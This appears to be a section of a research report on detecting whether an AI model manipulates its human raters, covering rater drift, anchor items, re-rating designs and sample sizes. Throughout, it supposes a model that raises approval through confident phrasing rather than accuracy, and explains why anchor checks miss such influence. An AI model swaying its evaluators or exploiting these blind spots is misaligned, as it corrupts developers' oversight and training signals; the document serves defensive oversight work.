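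A more serious weakness may be that some distorted texts scored almost as high as ordinary ones. News summaries that presented a conspiracy theory averaged 0.623, against 0.636 for summaries written by people. Peer reviews that misreported a paper's results averaged 0.893, against 0.901 for faithful ones. A distorted text can still mention the same people, methods and events, which is enough to identify its source. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they measure shared information, "not correctness", and that they didn't test agents that deliberately add overlapping detail.

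They studied AI outputs and AI judges. With human evaluators, the method would face another problem, because its guarantee assumes that people distort their reports independently, and a model that talks to all of them is a shared influence. The earlier evaluators approve 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their verdicts on the same answer match 63% of the time when half the answers are correct. On two unrelated answers, their verdicts would match 50.5% of the time and differ 49.5%. If matching verdicts count as a sign of a common source, the score is 0.63 + 0.495 − 1 = 0.125.

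Now suppose the model adds a confident phrase to half its answers, equally often to correct and wrong ones. Evaluators approve 90% of answers with the phrase and 20% of those without it, whether or not the answers are correct. Overall approval is still 55%, but two evaluators' verdicts match 75% of the time and the score rises to 0.245. The evaluators share about twice as much information as before, but none of it is about correctness.

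An unexposed comparison group would reveal the problem. If one evaluator in each pair judges the answers without the phrase, the score falls to zero, because her verdicts depend on correctness and her partner's depend on the phrase.

### Questions without a right answer

Reasonable evaluators may end up on different sides of a contested political question. A model that argues for one side may also change an evaluator's mind legitimately, by raising a point she hadn't considered. Comparing versions of the model that lean opposite ways can still show that the model caused a shift, but there is no answer key for deciding which group it misled.

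Short conversations with ordinary models may cause little steering of this kind. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model, and the voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position. The whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, which moved people more than 10 points further than ordinary conversations did. Ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter. A rater who works with a model every day gets far more exposure, so this finding is only modestly reassuring about AI oversight.

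To judge whether a shift was legitimate, a developer has to examine how the model produced it. Some checks are fairly simple, such as whether the model's factual claims were true and whether it left out the main opposing argument. A developer could also show each group the arguments used by the other group's version. If the groups' views then converge, one-sided information probably explains most of the gap. If their views stay apart, the first version may have influenced people through something other than its arguments, although people also tend to stick to views they have already expressed. A third group that reads both sets of arguments from the start would show where people settle when they hear both sides.

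A model's influence on raters is a problem for the developer even if every argument it made was honest. If raters judge the fairness of an answer about abortion differently depending on which version of the model they have been using, their verdicts partly reflect that version's influence. Training on those verdicts could pass its lean to the next version.

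## How does raters' judgment drift when nobody manipulates it?

Raters' standards change even when no AI system is influencing them. Someone who scores answers for months may get tired, learn the guidelines better, or start comparing each answer with the last few she read. A developer needs to know how much drift to expect without a model's influence before it can attribute rater drift to a model. Most of the evidence comes from people who mark exams and observe lessons.

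### Four kinds of drift

*Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes changes in raters' severity, accuracy and use of particular score categories. A common example of the last is centrality, a tendency for scores to cluster unduly around the middle of the scale (Jin and Eckes, 2022). A rater can also start to interpret the criteria differently, for instance by taking "clear" to mean "short".

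In this example, a rater scores five answers from 1 to 7, where 5 or more counts as approval. At first, her scores match the answers' true quality. The other rows show how she might score the same answers after each kind of drift.

| | A | B (long) | C | D | E (long) | Average | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 | D, E |
| More severe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | E |
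| Drawn to the middle | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | D, E |
| Less accurate | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 | C, E |
| Now penalises length | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | D |

Someone who watched only the average would miss two of these changes and couldn't tell the other two apart. The loss of accuracy makes manipulation hardest to detect. The rater still approves two answers out of five, but one of them is now C, which doesn't deserve approval. Her false approval rate has risen from zero to one in three, although nobody has influenced her.

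### Separating quality from severity

The simplest model of drift treats each score as a sum:

score = quality at time *t* + severity of rater *r* + noise.

Severity is the number of points a rater typically adds or takes off, so a strict rater has a negative severity. Noise covers everything else, such as one answer being unusually hard to judge.

Suppose Ann scores a model's answers in March and gives them an average of 70 out of 100. In June, she and Ben each score a random sample from a single batch, and her average is 74 while his is 62. The samples are of the same quality, so Ben must be about 12 points stricter. In September, Ben scores a new batch and gives an average of 66. Ann would have given it about 78, so quality has risen by eight points since March, although the raw average has fallen by four.

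The developer can put raters on one scale even if they don't all work together. For example, Ann and Carla can be compared through Ben if he overlaps with Ann in June and with Carla in August. Within each batch, raters must receive comparable items, ideally assigned at random, or a rater with harder items will look strict. The calculation also assumes that Ann's and Ben's severity stayed the same from March to September.

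Overlap can reveal a change in one rater, because the gap between her and her colleagues changes, but not a change that they all share. If Ann and Ben had both steadily become five points more lenient, their scores would look the same as they do now, but quality would have risen by only three points. In the model, a five-point rise in every rater's leniency in September has the same effect on the scores as a five-point rise in September's quality. Hiring more raters or collecting more scores does not help. The developer needs something from outside the model, such as fixed items whose quality can't have changed, or a separate measure of outcomes.

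So if a model makes every rater more generous, a developer who adjusts carefully for severity will record the generosity as better quality.

### Two reviewers of an AI interviewer

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October, Zhang and Esposito (2026) applied this model to Zara, an AI system in commercial use that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, human reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews and scored nine aspects of Zara's performance, such as delays, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A scored interviews from all 14 batches and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took over roughly half the work. A third reviewer scored only 47 recordings, so the results depend almost entirely on reviewers A and B.

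Reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's on the same batches. An interview's batch explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. When reviewer B joined, the drop in raw scores cancelled out most of Zara's improvement, leaving a raw trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. After adjusting for how strictly each reviewer scored, Zhang and Esposito estimated that quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and 10 August. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also rose.

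No single correction would have worked for every aspect, because reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than reviewer A about delays but only 0.13 stricter about conversation structure, and he flagged critical failures less often. The two disagreed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and mostly agreed on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing. If drift over time follows the same pattern, a shift in how raters answer a plain factual question is more suspicious than a shift in how they judge tone.

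The gap between the reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, which is more variation than chance would normally produce. This suggests that at least one reviewer's judgment drifted, though the gap had no consistent trend. Both reviewers could also have relaxed their standards as they got used to Zara. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that this would look the same as an improvement in the agent, and they assume it didn't happen.

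Support tickets provide a check on that assumption. Between May and September, the number of tickets about interviews stayed roughly flat, while technical tickets and the number of interviews both grew. Interview tickets therefore fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets, and by about 7% a month per interview. Growing leniency among reviewers does not make applicants complain less, so the decline is evidence of a real improvement. The size of that improvement is hard to estimate from tickets, because only some applicants who have a bad interview complain, and the mix of applicants changed over the summer.

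Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly such an evaluation goes out of date. Zara's adjusted scores moved even between the firm's logged software releases, typically by 0.086 standard deviations a week. Because these unexplained movements accumulate, after about five weeks without new ratings the uncertainty would be as large as the biggest change they saw around any release, 0.20 standard deviations. The five-week estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks, and most of the unexplained movement was a single jump in late May. The adjusted scores would also include any drift the reviewers shared. Even so, comparing this month's ratings with a baseline from last spring could easily make ordinary movement look suspicious.

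### Trained raters over days and years

A rater's severity may not stay constant for long. Zhang and Esposito themselves cite work by Congdon and McQueen (2000) on large-scale exam marking as evidence that it drifts.

Drift can be much larger than the change in quality raters are meant to measure. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) analysed observers' ratings of 458 middle-school teachers over two years. The quality of teaching changed little, but the observers' standards drifted a great deal in their first days of scoring and kept drifting for nearly two years. If people who rate AI behave similarly and a developer hires new raters to judge a new model, ordinary drift will be largest just after the release, when the developer is also looking for the model's effects.

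Raters in the same exam can drift in different ways. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high-school students take for college credit. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring went on, while others changed how they used the categories of the scale. Adjusting scores for each rater's average would not correct either kind of drift.

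A developer also can't measure raters' severity once and reuse the figures indefinitely. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. It reports that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, which made it difficult, though not impossible, to predict one year's ratings from another's. Past data became less useful as raters joined and left the group.

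Drift can nevertheless have a tiny effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* covers three yearly rounds of a school assessment. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly more severe about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. Together these changes moved students' results by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. The company sells test scoring, so it has an interest in showing that its scoring is stable, but the result is plausible because opposite drifts on different qualities partly cancel in a total. In the statewide reading and writing assessment covered by *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, however, comparisons between years were misleading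 unless the researchers allowed for changes in the raters.

Small average drift is less reassuring for AI ratings than for exams, because a student's result combines many scores, while a developer may care about a two-point rise in approval on one type of answer. The drift that matters most may also be the hardest to detect. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford simulated raters with known drift and tried to identify them from their scores. Their methods worked well for several kinds of drift when the effects were at least moderate. But the methods had a better than even chance of detecting practice effects (a rater becoming more accurate) or fatigue (a rater becoming less accurate) only when the effects were very large. A developer could therefore find no sign of fatigue in its records even though tired raters were approving more bad answers.

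### The influence of the previous item

Severity can also change from one item to the next. To study this, researchers use extensions of the Rasch model, a standard tool in exam research that turns quality and severity into the probability of each score. In a simple version, the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a 4 rather than a 3 is

quality of the item − severity of the rater − difficulty of the step from 3 to 4.

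Here a strict rater has a positive severity. If the total is zero, scores of 3 and 4 are equally likely. If the rater then becomes one unit stricter, the odds of a 4 over a 3 fall to about 0.37 to 1, so she picks the 4 about 27% of the time when choosing between the two.

A simple many-facet Rasch model gives each rater one fixed severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets a rater's severity towards the current item depend on the quality of the previous item they rated. It estimates the strength of this effect separately for each rater. After an excellent answer, one rater might mark an ordinary answer more harshly, while another might mark it more generously. The model also lets raters' ability to tell good items from bad ones change gradually over a session, as they learn or tire.

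Order effects can make a model look better or more persuasive than it is. If every answer from an updated model appears straight after a poor answer from the old one, the contrast alone may raise the updated model's scores. Randomising the order prevents this, and developers can check for it if they keep a record of the order.

A more detailed model does not remove the problem of shared drift. Mignemi and colleagues assume that the quality of everything the raters judge comes from one unchanging distribution, so any rise in scores over time must come from the raters. That assumption is usually false for AI developers, because they keep updating their AI models to change the quality of the answers.

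### When bad answers become rare

Improving a model changes the mix of answers its raters see, and that may change their standards. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed that people often widen a category as its examples become rarer. In the first of seven experiments, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones less common for some of the students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The standards of the other students, who saw a steady share of blue dots, hardly changed.

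The effect persisted even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, instructed them to be consistent and offered them money for consistency. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

The last experiment is closest to an AI rater's job. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then began rejecting ambiguous proposals they would have allowed earlier.

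If raters treat "bad answer" in the same way, they will become stricter as a model improves. Suppose 1,000 answers include 500 good ones, 300 bad ones and 200 borderline ones. Raters approve all the good answers and half the borderline ones, so the approval rate is 60%. An update then turns 200 of the bad answers into good ones. With unchanged standards, approval would rise to 80%. If raters now reject nine in ten of the borderline answers, it rises only to 72%, which hides eight percentage points of the improvement. Stricter standards could also hide eight points of approval that a model had gained through manipulation.

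The reverse experiment suggests a possible false alarm. If developers start sending raters harder tasks, bad answers become more common, and raters may approve borderline answers they used to reject, even though nobody is manipulating them.

However, rarity can have the opposite effect when people search for something hidden. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that, in most research on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to say they have found one. Checking long programs for bugs may be more like visual search than like judging the colour of a dot. As a model improves and bugs become rare, a rater may overlook a larger share of those that remain. Her false approval rate would then rise, just as it would if the model had learned to hide its mistakes.

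The two lines of research support opposite predictions about raters of improving models, and the participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments did short laboratory tasks and were not professional AI raters. A developer could use the same experimental design to find out which effect dominates in its own work. It would randomly assign raters to see either a steady or a falling share of bad answers and compare how the two groups judge the same borderline answers. All the answers would come from the same version of the model, so any difference between the groups would come from the mix of answers.

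## What do anchor items and re-rating detect, and what do they miss?

A developer can use anchor items to distinguish a drift shared by all raters from a real improvement in the model. An anchor item is a fixed item with a trusted label that raters score again at intervals. If raters start approving anchors they used to reject, their standards have changed.

### Choosing, hiding and replacing anchors

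English school exams use anchors, called "seeds", on a very large scale. The exams regulator's guide, *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (Ofqual, 2026), explains that senior examiners choose real student answers before marking starts and agree a mark for each. Exam boards mix these at random into examiners' on-screen work without telling them which they are. An examiner whose mark is far from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain, and the board may check her earlier marking. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the work, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016).

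A developer could adapt this to AI outputs in four steps:

1. Choose outputs that cover the topics and levels of quality raters normally see, and have experts label each one. The experts should never have worked with the model, since otherwise its influence could end up in the labels.
2. Mix the anchors into normal work at random times, in the same format as new outputs.
3. Compare raters' verdicts with the labels, and also with their own verdicts on the anchors at the start.
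4. Replace anchors that raters have seen too often or whose labels are out of date.

Suppose there are 100 good anchors and 100 bad ones. In January, raters approve 90 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones. In July, they again approve 90 of the good ones, but 55 of the bad ones. The false approval rate has risen from 40% to 55% on the same outputs, so the raters have become worse at rejecting bad work. Without the January baseline, the developer couldn't tell whether the raters had always made this many mistakes.

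Easy anchors are of little use for detecting drift in raters' standards, because lenient and strict raters alike will reject a program that doesn't run. In 2015, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark in 94.7% of about 2.2 million checks on physics seeds (answers with an agreed mark), and the rest were almost evenly divided between too harsh and too generous. But Rhead and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't make a seed a good one, because students may have left the question blank. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) selects questions whose correct answer is highly certain to check people who compare AI answers. That makes sense for catching careless annotators, but to detect drift a developer also needs borderline items, even though experts will find them harder to label.

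Companies that hire annotators online call anchor items gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites research suggesting that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so 20 for 400 labels. This rule of thumb is for estimating how good a worker is overall, and detecting a small change in her standards would take more gold questions.

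### Memory, recognition and bad labels

A rater who remembers an anchor may repeat her old verdict, which hides any change in her standards. This is a practical problem even in large exams. Ofqual's *Quality of marking* guide includes instructions for exam boards on reporting cases where an examiner marked the same seed (an anchor item) more than once. A rater who gives 50 verdicts a day, 5% of them on anchors, would use up a pool of 200 anchors in 80 working days.

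Small pools of gold questions also become less effective over time because workers notice the repeats and flag them. Workers can collude, so someone may recognize a gold question they have never judged. A larger pool helps, but it takes more of experts' time, which is expensive. Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed creating gold questions automatically from data that people had already labelled, using manual audits to decide how to alter the data. For example, a developer could reverse one comparison in a verified program, but this produces only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

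Raters who recognize anchor items can distort the results even if they are conscientious. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that workers who could tell which questions were gold spent more time on them but did not neglect the others. The overall quality of their work went up, but when raters take extra care on the anchors, a monitor can no longer use those items to tell how they judge everything else. Raters may, for instance, approve more bad outputs in ordinary work while still rejecting every bad anchor.

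Labels can also be wrong from the start. Rhead and colleagues had to assume that the process for settling seed marks introduced no bias, and they note that exam boards keep no formal record of exactly who settled each mark. Wrong labels make raters appear to drift when their judgment improves, but not while they keep judging the items the same way. If 10 of the 100 anchors that experts labelled bad are actually good, raters who learn to recognise good work will approve more of those 10. Their false approval rate will then seem to rise, and retraining them on the labels would make their judgment worse.

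Other labels are correct at first but become outdated. An answer that recommends a software library may deserve approval until someone finds a security flaw in the library. Experts should recheck the labels periodically. When the developer replaces anchors, raters should judge the old and new sets during the same weeks. If they approve 60% of the old set and 66% of the new one, the six-point difference comes from the items. Without this overlap, the developer would mistake the difference for raters becoming more lenient.

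### Was it the system or the judge?

Anchors can also help detect changes in AI judges, which occur when a company updates the underlying model or rewrites the judge's instructions. In the preprint *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a way to tell whether an AI product's scores are falling because the product has got worse or because its judge has changed. No human evaluators took part, although the anchors' labels came from human ratings.

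In Li's main set-up, a cheap AI judge scores every output, and a more expensive one scores a random 30% as a check. After every fifth output, the expensive judge also re-scores one of 200 human-labelled anchors. Li uses two e-processes, running measures of evidence that one can inspect at any time and that rarely grow large if nothing has changed. The first grows when the quality of live outputs seems to fall. The second grows when the gap between the expensive judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors moves away from its starting value.

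For a judge that may have become harsher, each new anchor score multiplies the second measure by

1 + λ × (starting gap − current gap).

Here Li rescales the gap to run from 0 to 1, and λ, which may depend only on earlier scores, is the size of a bet that the judge has changed. A mirror-image version tests for leniency. Suppose the judge becomes harsher by 0.1 on every anchor, on a 0-to-1 scale. The rescaled gap falls by half as much, 0.05. With λ at 1, each anchor score multiplies the evidence by 1.05, so the evidence passes an alarm level of 100 after 95 anchor scores, or 475 live outputs.

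A changed judge also distorts the scores of live outputs, so the live alarm may sound first even when the product is fine. Li's rule therefore waits before blaming the system:

- If the anchor alarm sounds before the live alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it, the judge gets the blame. The same applies if only the anchor alarm sounds.
- If the live alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that window, the system gets the blame.
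- If neither sounds, there is no verdict.

Li ran this on two collections of human-rated AI outputs, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300.

| Test | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Detected a new version of the judge | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Blamed the judge after a stricter prompt, 50-output window | 91 of 120 runs | 115 of 120 runs |
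| Blamed the judge after a stricter prompt, 300-output window | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms when nothing had changed | 2 of 60 runs | 2 of 60 runs |
| False alarms when nothing had changed, repeated z-tests | 75% of runs | 67% of runs |

The new version was a different Google Gemini model, which raised average scores by at most about 0.07. Detecting this small change took many anchors and a median of about 500 outputs. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 outputs, Li's method detected it in 4 of 60 runs. The perfect result on the answers probably includes a little luck, because the detection rate is 97% in a comparison that appears to leave out alarms before the change.

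The method never blamed the system for the new version, but Li points out that this was partly inevitable. The live alarm responds only to falling scores, and the new version was more generous. The stricter prompt is a better test because it pushed the live scores down. It shifted scores further on the summaries, which made the change easier to detect and explains the better results there. (Li's text gives a perfect 240 out of 240 for summaries, but the results table covers 120 runs.)

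In half of those 120 runs, however, the system had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, because a changed judge's view of the system shouldn't be trusted until the judge has been recalibrated. That is sensible, but 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on the answers therefore left a real fault unreported. A developer who finds that raters' standards have moved should keep investigating the model too.

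Having too few anchors can be worse than having none, because they can support the wrong conclusion. In another test, Li made the judge's scores harsher by 0.25. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 outputs, the rule attributed the change to the system's answers in 48 of 60 runs, although only the judge had changed. The live alarm went off long before enough anchor evidence could build up.

The z-tests in the table follow what Li describes as standard industry practice. They compared recent anchor scores with the baseline after every new score, at the usual 5% level. Each test adds a chance of a false alarm, so most runs produced one even though nothing had changed. Li also tried an older method, Page–Hinkley, after calibrating it on unchanged data. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but it detected the new judge version in only 8% of the runs on answers and 40% of those on summaries.

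Pooling data across topics can hide a local fault. Li planted a mild fault that affected one quality score in one topic. A monitor that combined all the topics never found it, whether the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the outputs, while one that kept topics separate could find it with the same amount of scoring. Averaging dilutes the fault's effect. If six topics are equally common, a fall of 0.30 in one lowers the overall average by only 0.05, which is the slack Li's monitor allows.

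Li nevertheless pools the anchors across topics to get more evidence from each one, and acknowledges that this makes it harder to detect a change confined to one topic. The risk seems greater for manipulation, because a model might influence raters only on, say, medical questions, where they feel least sure of themselves. A developer with enough anchors should therefore also check them by topic.

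An AI judge can normally score the same anchor many times without remembering it, but a person can't. Under Li's schedule, a rater who judges 50 live outputs a day would score all 200 anchors in 20 working days. A developer could divide the anchors among many raters, which would reveal drift common to all of them but provide less evidence about any one rater.

### Influence that anchors miss

Li proves that a change in the system can't affect the anchor scores, which depend only on the fixed items, their labels and the judge. This lets the method distinguish changes in the system from changes in the judge, but it is also the main limitation of using anchors to detect manipulation.

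Suppose an updated model starts its answers with "As any experienced engineer would expect", and this makes raters approve eight percentage points more of them. The anchors don't contain the phrase, so raters judge them as before. The developer sees approval rise while anchor ratings stay steady, and concludes that the raters' standards haven't changed and the model has improved. The standards haven't changed, but approval rose because of the phrase, which affects raters only while they are reading answers that contain it.

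Anchors can reveal influence that raters carry over to other work. After months with a model that presents length as a sign of care, a rater may come to prefer long answers from any source, and her verdicts on long anchors will change. In Li's experiments, the judge changed because someone had replaced it or rewritten its prompt, so tracing a change to the judge ruled out the system as the cause. That inference doesn't hold for human evaluators, because the model they rate can change their standards.

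Adding some of the new outputs to the anchor set won't fix the blind spot, because raters didn't judge those outputs before the influence began. Evaluators who have never worked with the model can rate them to provide a baseline.

### Re-rating old outputs

A developer can ask current raters to re-rate last year's outputs, even if those outputs have no trusted label. But the choice of outputs can make raters seem to have drifted when they haven't. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) studied this problem for ETS, an American testing organisation that compares exam scoring between years.

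Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and 60% of answers are correct, so raters approve 70% of answers overall. The developer takes 100 answers that raters approved last year and 100 that they rejected. This year's raters, who have exactly the same standards, approve about 79 of the first hundred and 50 of the second, because some of the original verdicts were mistakes. Approval of the 200 answers has risen from 50% to 64%, so raters appear to have become more lenient. They would have appeared stricter if the developer had re-rated only the approved answers, because approval would have fallen from 100% to 79%.

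In simulations covering 78,750 combinations of conditions, Donoghue and Sgammato found that the usual test kept false alarms under control only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original data. A balanced sample like the one above produced far too many. Their remedy is to have a second rater score some of the work when it is first rated. In the example, last year's second raters would also have approved about 50 of the 100 rejected answers, so the same result this year would not indicate drift. Versions of this method had average false-alarm rates of roughly 1% to 2% and detected real drift in 75% to 79% of simulated cases on average, though less often in small samples. A developer has to plan for the second ratings in advance because they can't be collected a year later.

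Raters shouldn't see the old verdicts when they judge again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a similar risk with AI judges by showing them randomly chosen scores presented as an earlier judge's. According to its subtitle, prior scores "compromise evaluation independence". People may well be influenced in the same way, and hiding the verdicts takes almost no effort.

### Crossing old and new outputs with two groups

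Re-rating is much more informative when evaluators who have worked with the model (the exposed group) and evaluators who haven't (the unexposed group) judge the same mix of outputs, some from before a model update and some from after it, all responding to similar tasks. The developer shuffles the outputs, removes dates and version names, and leaves out anything the evaluators have judged before. Ideally, the developer randomly assigned evaluators to the two groups months earlier, and the unexposed group spent those months rating something else, so both groups have the same amount of practice.

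Suppose that when the old outputs were current, the exposed evaluators approved 70% of them, and that they now approve 80% of the new ones. The developer's ordinary records show a ten-point rise. Crossed re-rating could then produce any of these patterns:

| Pattern | Exposed, old outputs | Exposed, new outputs | Unexposed, old outputs | Unexposed, new outputs | Extra rise among exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
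| A | 70% | 80% | 70% | 72% | 8 points |
| B | 78% | 80% | 70% | 72% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 0 |

The last column is the rise from old to new outputs among exposed evaluators minus the rise among unexposed ones. In pattern A, it is (80 − 70) − (72 − 70) = 8.

In pattern A, the groups agree about the old outputs, but approval of the new ones is eight points higher among evaluators who have worked with the model. These evaluators haven't become more generous in general, so anchors made from older material would miss the difference. They may have come to trust a confident tone that means little to newcomers, or they may have learned to follow how the model lays out a proof and so recognise correct answers that newcomers reject. Checking the outputs against a trusted key would help distinguish these explanations, because undeserved trust should raise approval of wrong answers, while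 better understanding should mainly raise approval of correct ones.

Pattern B shows a general change of standard, which anchors would reveal. The exposed evaluators are eight points more generous towards both old and new outputs, and the update accounts for only two points of the rise. If the developer assigned people at random, working with the model probably caused the change, but the model may have manipulated the evaluators or they may just have got used to its mistakes. Without random assignment, ordinary drift or a difference in hiring could also explain it.

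In pattern C, both groups approve ten points more of the new outputs. Either the update made the model better, or its outputs persuade people the first time they see them. An invented statistic, for example, can mislead a newcomer as easily as a regular rater. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose after training although accuracy barely changed. Their evaluators did not have months of experience with the model, so their approvals could have produced this pattern.

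Comparing more verdicts can't separate the two explanations of pattern C, so the developer has to check whether the answers were correct. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Accuracy must then rise by 20 points to explain a 10-point rise in approval. If experts find that 60% of the old answers and 80% of the new ones are correct, the improvement explains the whole rise. If they find 60% in both cases, the model's answers have become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The tasks should have correct answers that haven't changed since the old outputs were produced, or those outputs will look worse merely because they are out of date.

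Real results will often be a mixture. Suppose exposed evaluators approve 75% of old outputs and 85% of new ones, while unexposed evaluators approve 70% and 74%. The 15-point difference between 70% and 85% has three parts. Five points are a general change of standard, since exposed evaluators also approve more of the old outputs. Four points are the gain that new outputs show even with unexposed evaluators. The remaining six points appear only when exposed evaluators judge new outputs. Each part has its own possible causes, and the four-point gain still needs to be checked against outcomes.

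It is hard to keep a group of evaluators unexposed. Judging a few hundred of the model's outputs exposes them to it, so the developer must either recruit new people for each round or limit how many outputs each person judges. Each new group must also resemble the last one, or a difference between rounds may come from the evaluators rather than the model.

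## How many ratings does it take to see a small effect?

A developer using crossed re-rating can attribute an eight-point rise in approval to evaluators' experience with a model only if the rise is clearly larger than chance would produce. A cautious model might shift verdicts by only one point, or shift only a few people's verdicts. Before collecting any ratings, the developer has to decide the smallest effect it wants to detect.

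### The basic calculation

Suppose a developer compares the approval rates of two versions of a model, using *n* ratings of each. If both versions have an approval rate of *p* and the ratings are independent, the standard error, or typical difference due to chance, is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting shifts in either direction, the developer has to ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. But it would then miss a real shift of exactly that size half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is there, the real shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the shift *d* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

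*n* per group = 2(*z*(α/2) + *z*(β))² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where α is the risk of a false alarm, β is the risk of missing the shift, and the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. If evaluators approve 70% of outputs, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21. Keeping that figure throughout, which is slightly inexact because approval changes, gives these sample sizes:

| Shift in approval | Independent ratings per group |
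|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 |
| 5 points | 1,300 |
| 2 points | 8,200 |
| 1 point | 33,000 |
| 0.4 points | 206,000 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it. The formula also assumes that the developer tests once, after collecting all the ratings. Testing repeatedly during collection produces extra false alarms.

### Ratings by the same person

The figure of 33,000 ratings would be right if each came from a different person. In practice, each evaluator gives many ratings, which resemble one another because some evaluators are more lenient than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between evaluators. With 70% approval overall, even a ρ of 0.05 means that evaluators' personal approval rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so it would be normal for one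 evaluator to approve 60% of outputs and another 80%.

Collecting more ratings from a lenient evaluator doesn't average out her leniency. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* credits Donner, Birkett and Buck with a simple correction, the design effect. If each evaluator gives *m* ratings and all her ratings fall in the same group, the required number grows by a factor of

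1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

With 100 ratings per evaluator and ρ at 0.05, the factor is 5.95. Detecting a one-point shift then takes about 196,000 ratings per group, from some 2,000 evaluators per group. Spreading the work over more people reduces the total:

| Ratings per evaluator | Evaluators per group | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 196,000 |
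| 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.7 million |

Going from 100 to 1,000 ratings per evaluator multiplies the total number of ratings by almost nine and reduces the number of evaluators needed by only about 300. However many ratings an evaluator gives, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings, which is 20 here, and her first 100 are already worth about 17. A developer should therefore usually spend its money on more evaluators, although hiring many new ones at once has a drawback, because evaluators tend to drift most in their first days.

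These totals depend heavily on ρ, which is an assumption. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. With 100 ratings per evaluator, that range means 66,000 to 359,000 ratings per group. ρ could easily be higher for raters. Differences between the reviewers of the AI interviewer Zara accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. Uneven workloads also increase the number of ratings needed. If half the evaluators give 20 ratings and half give 180, the average is still 100, but the requirement rises from 196,000 to about 302,000.

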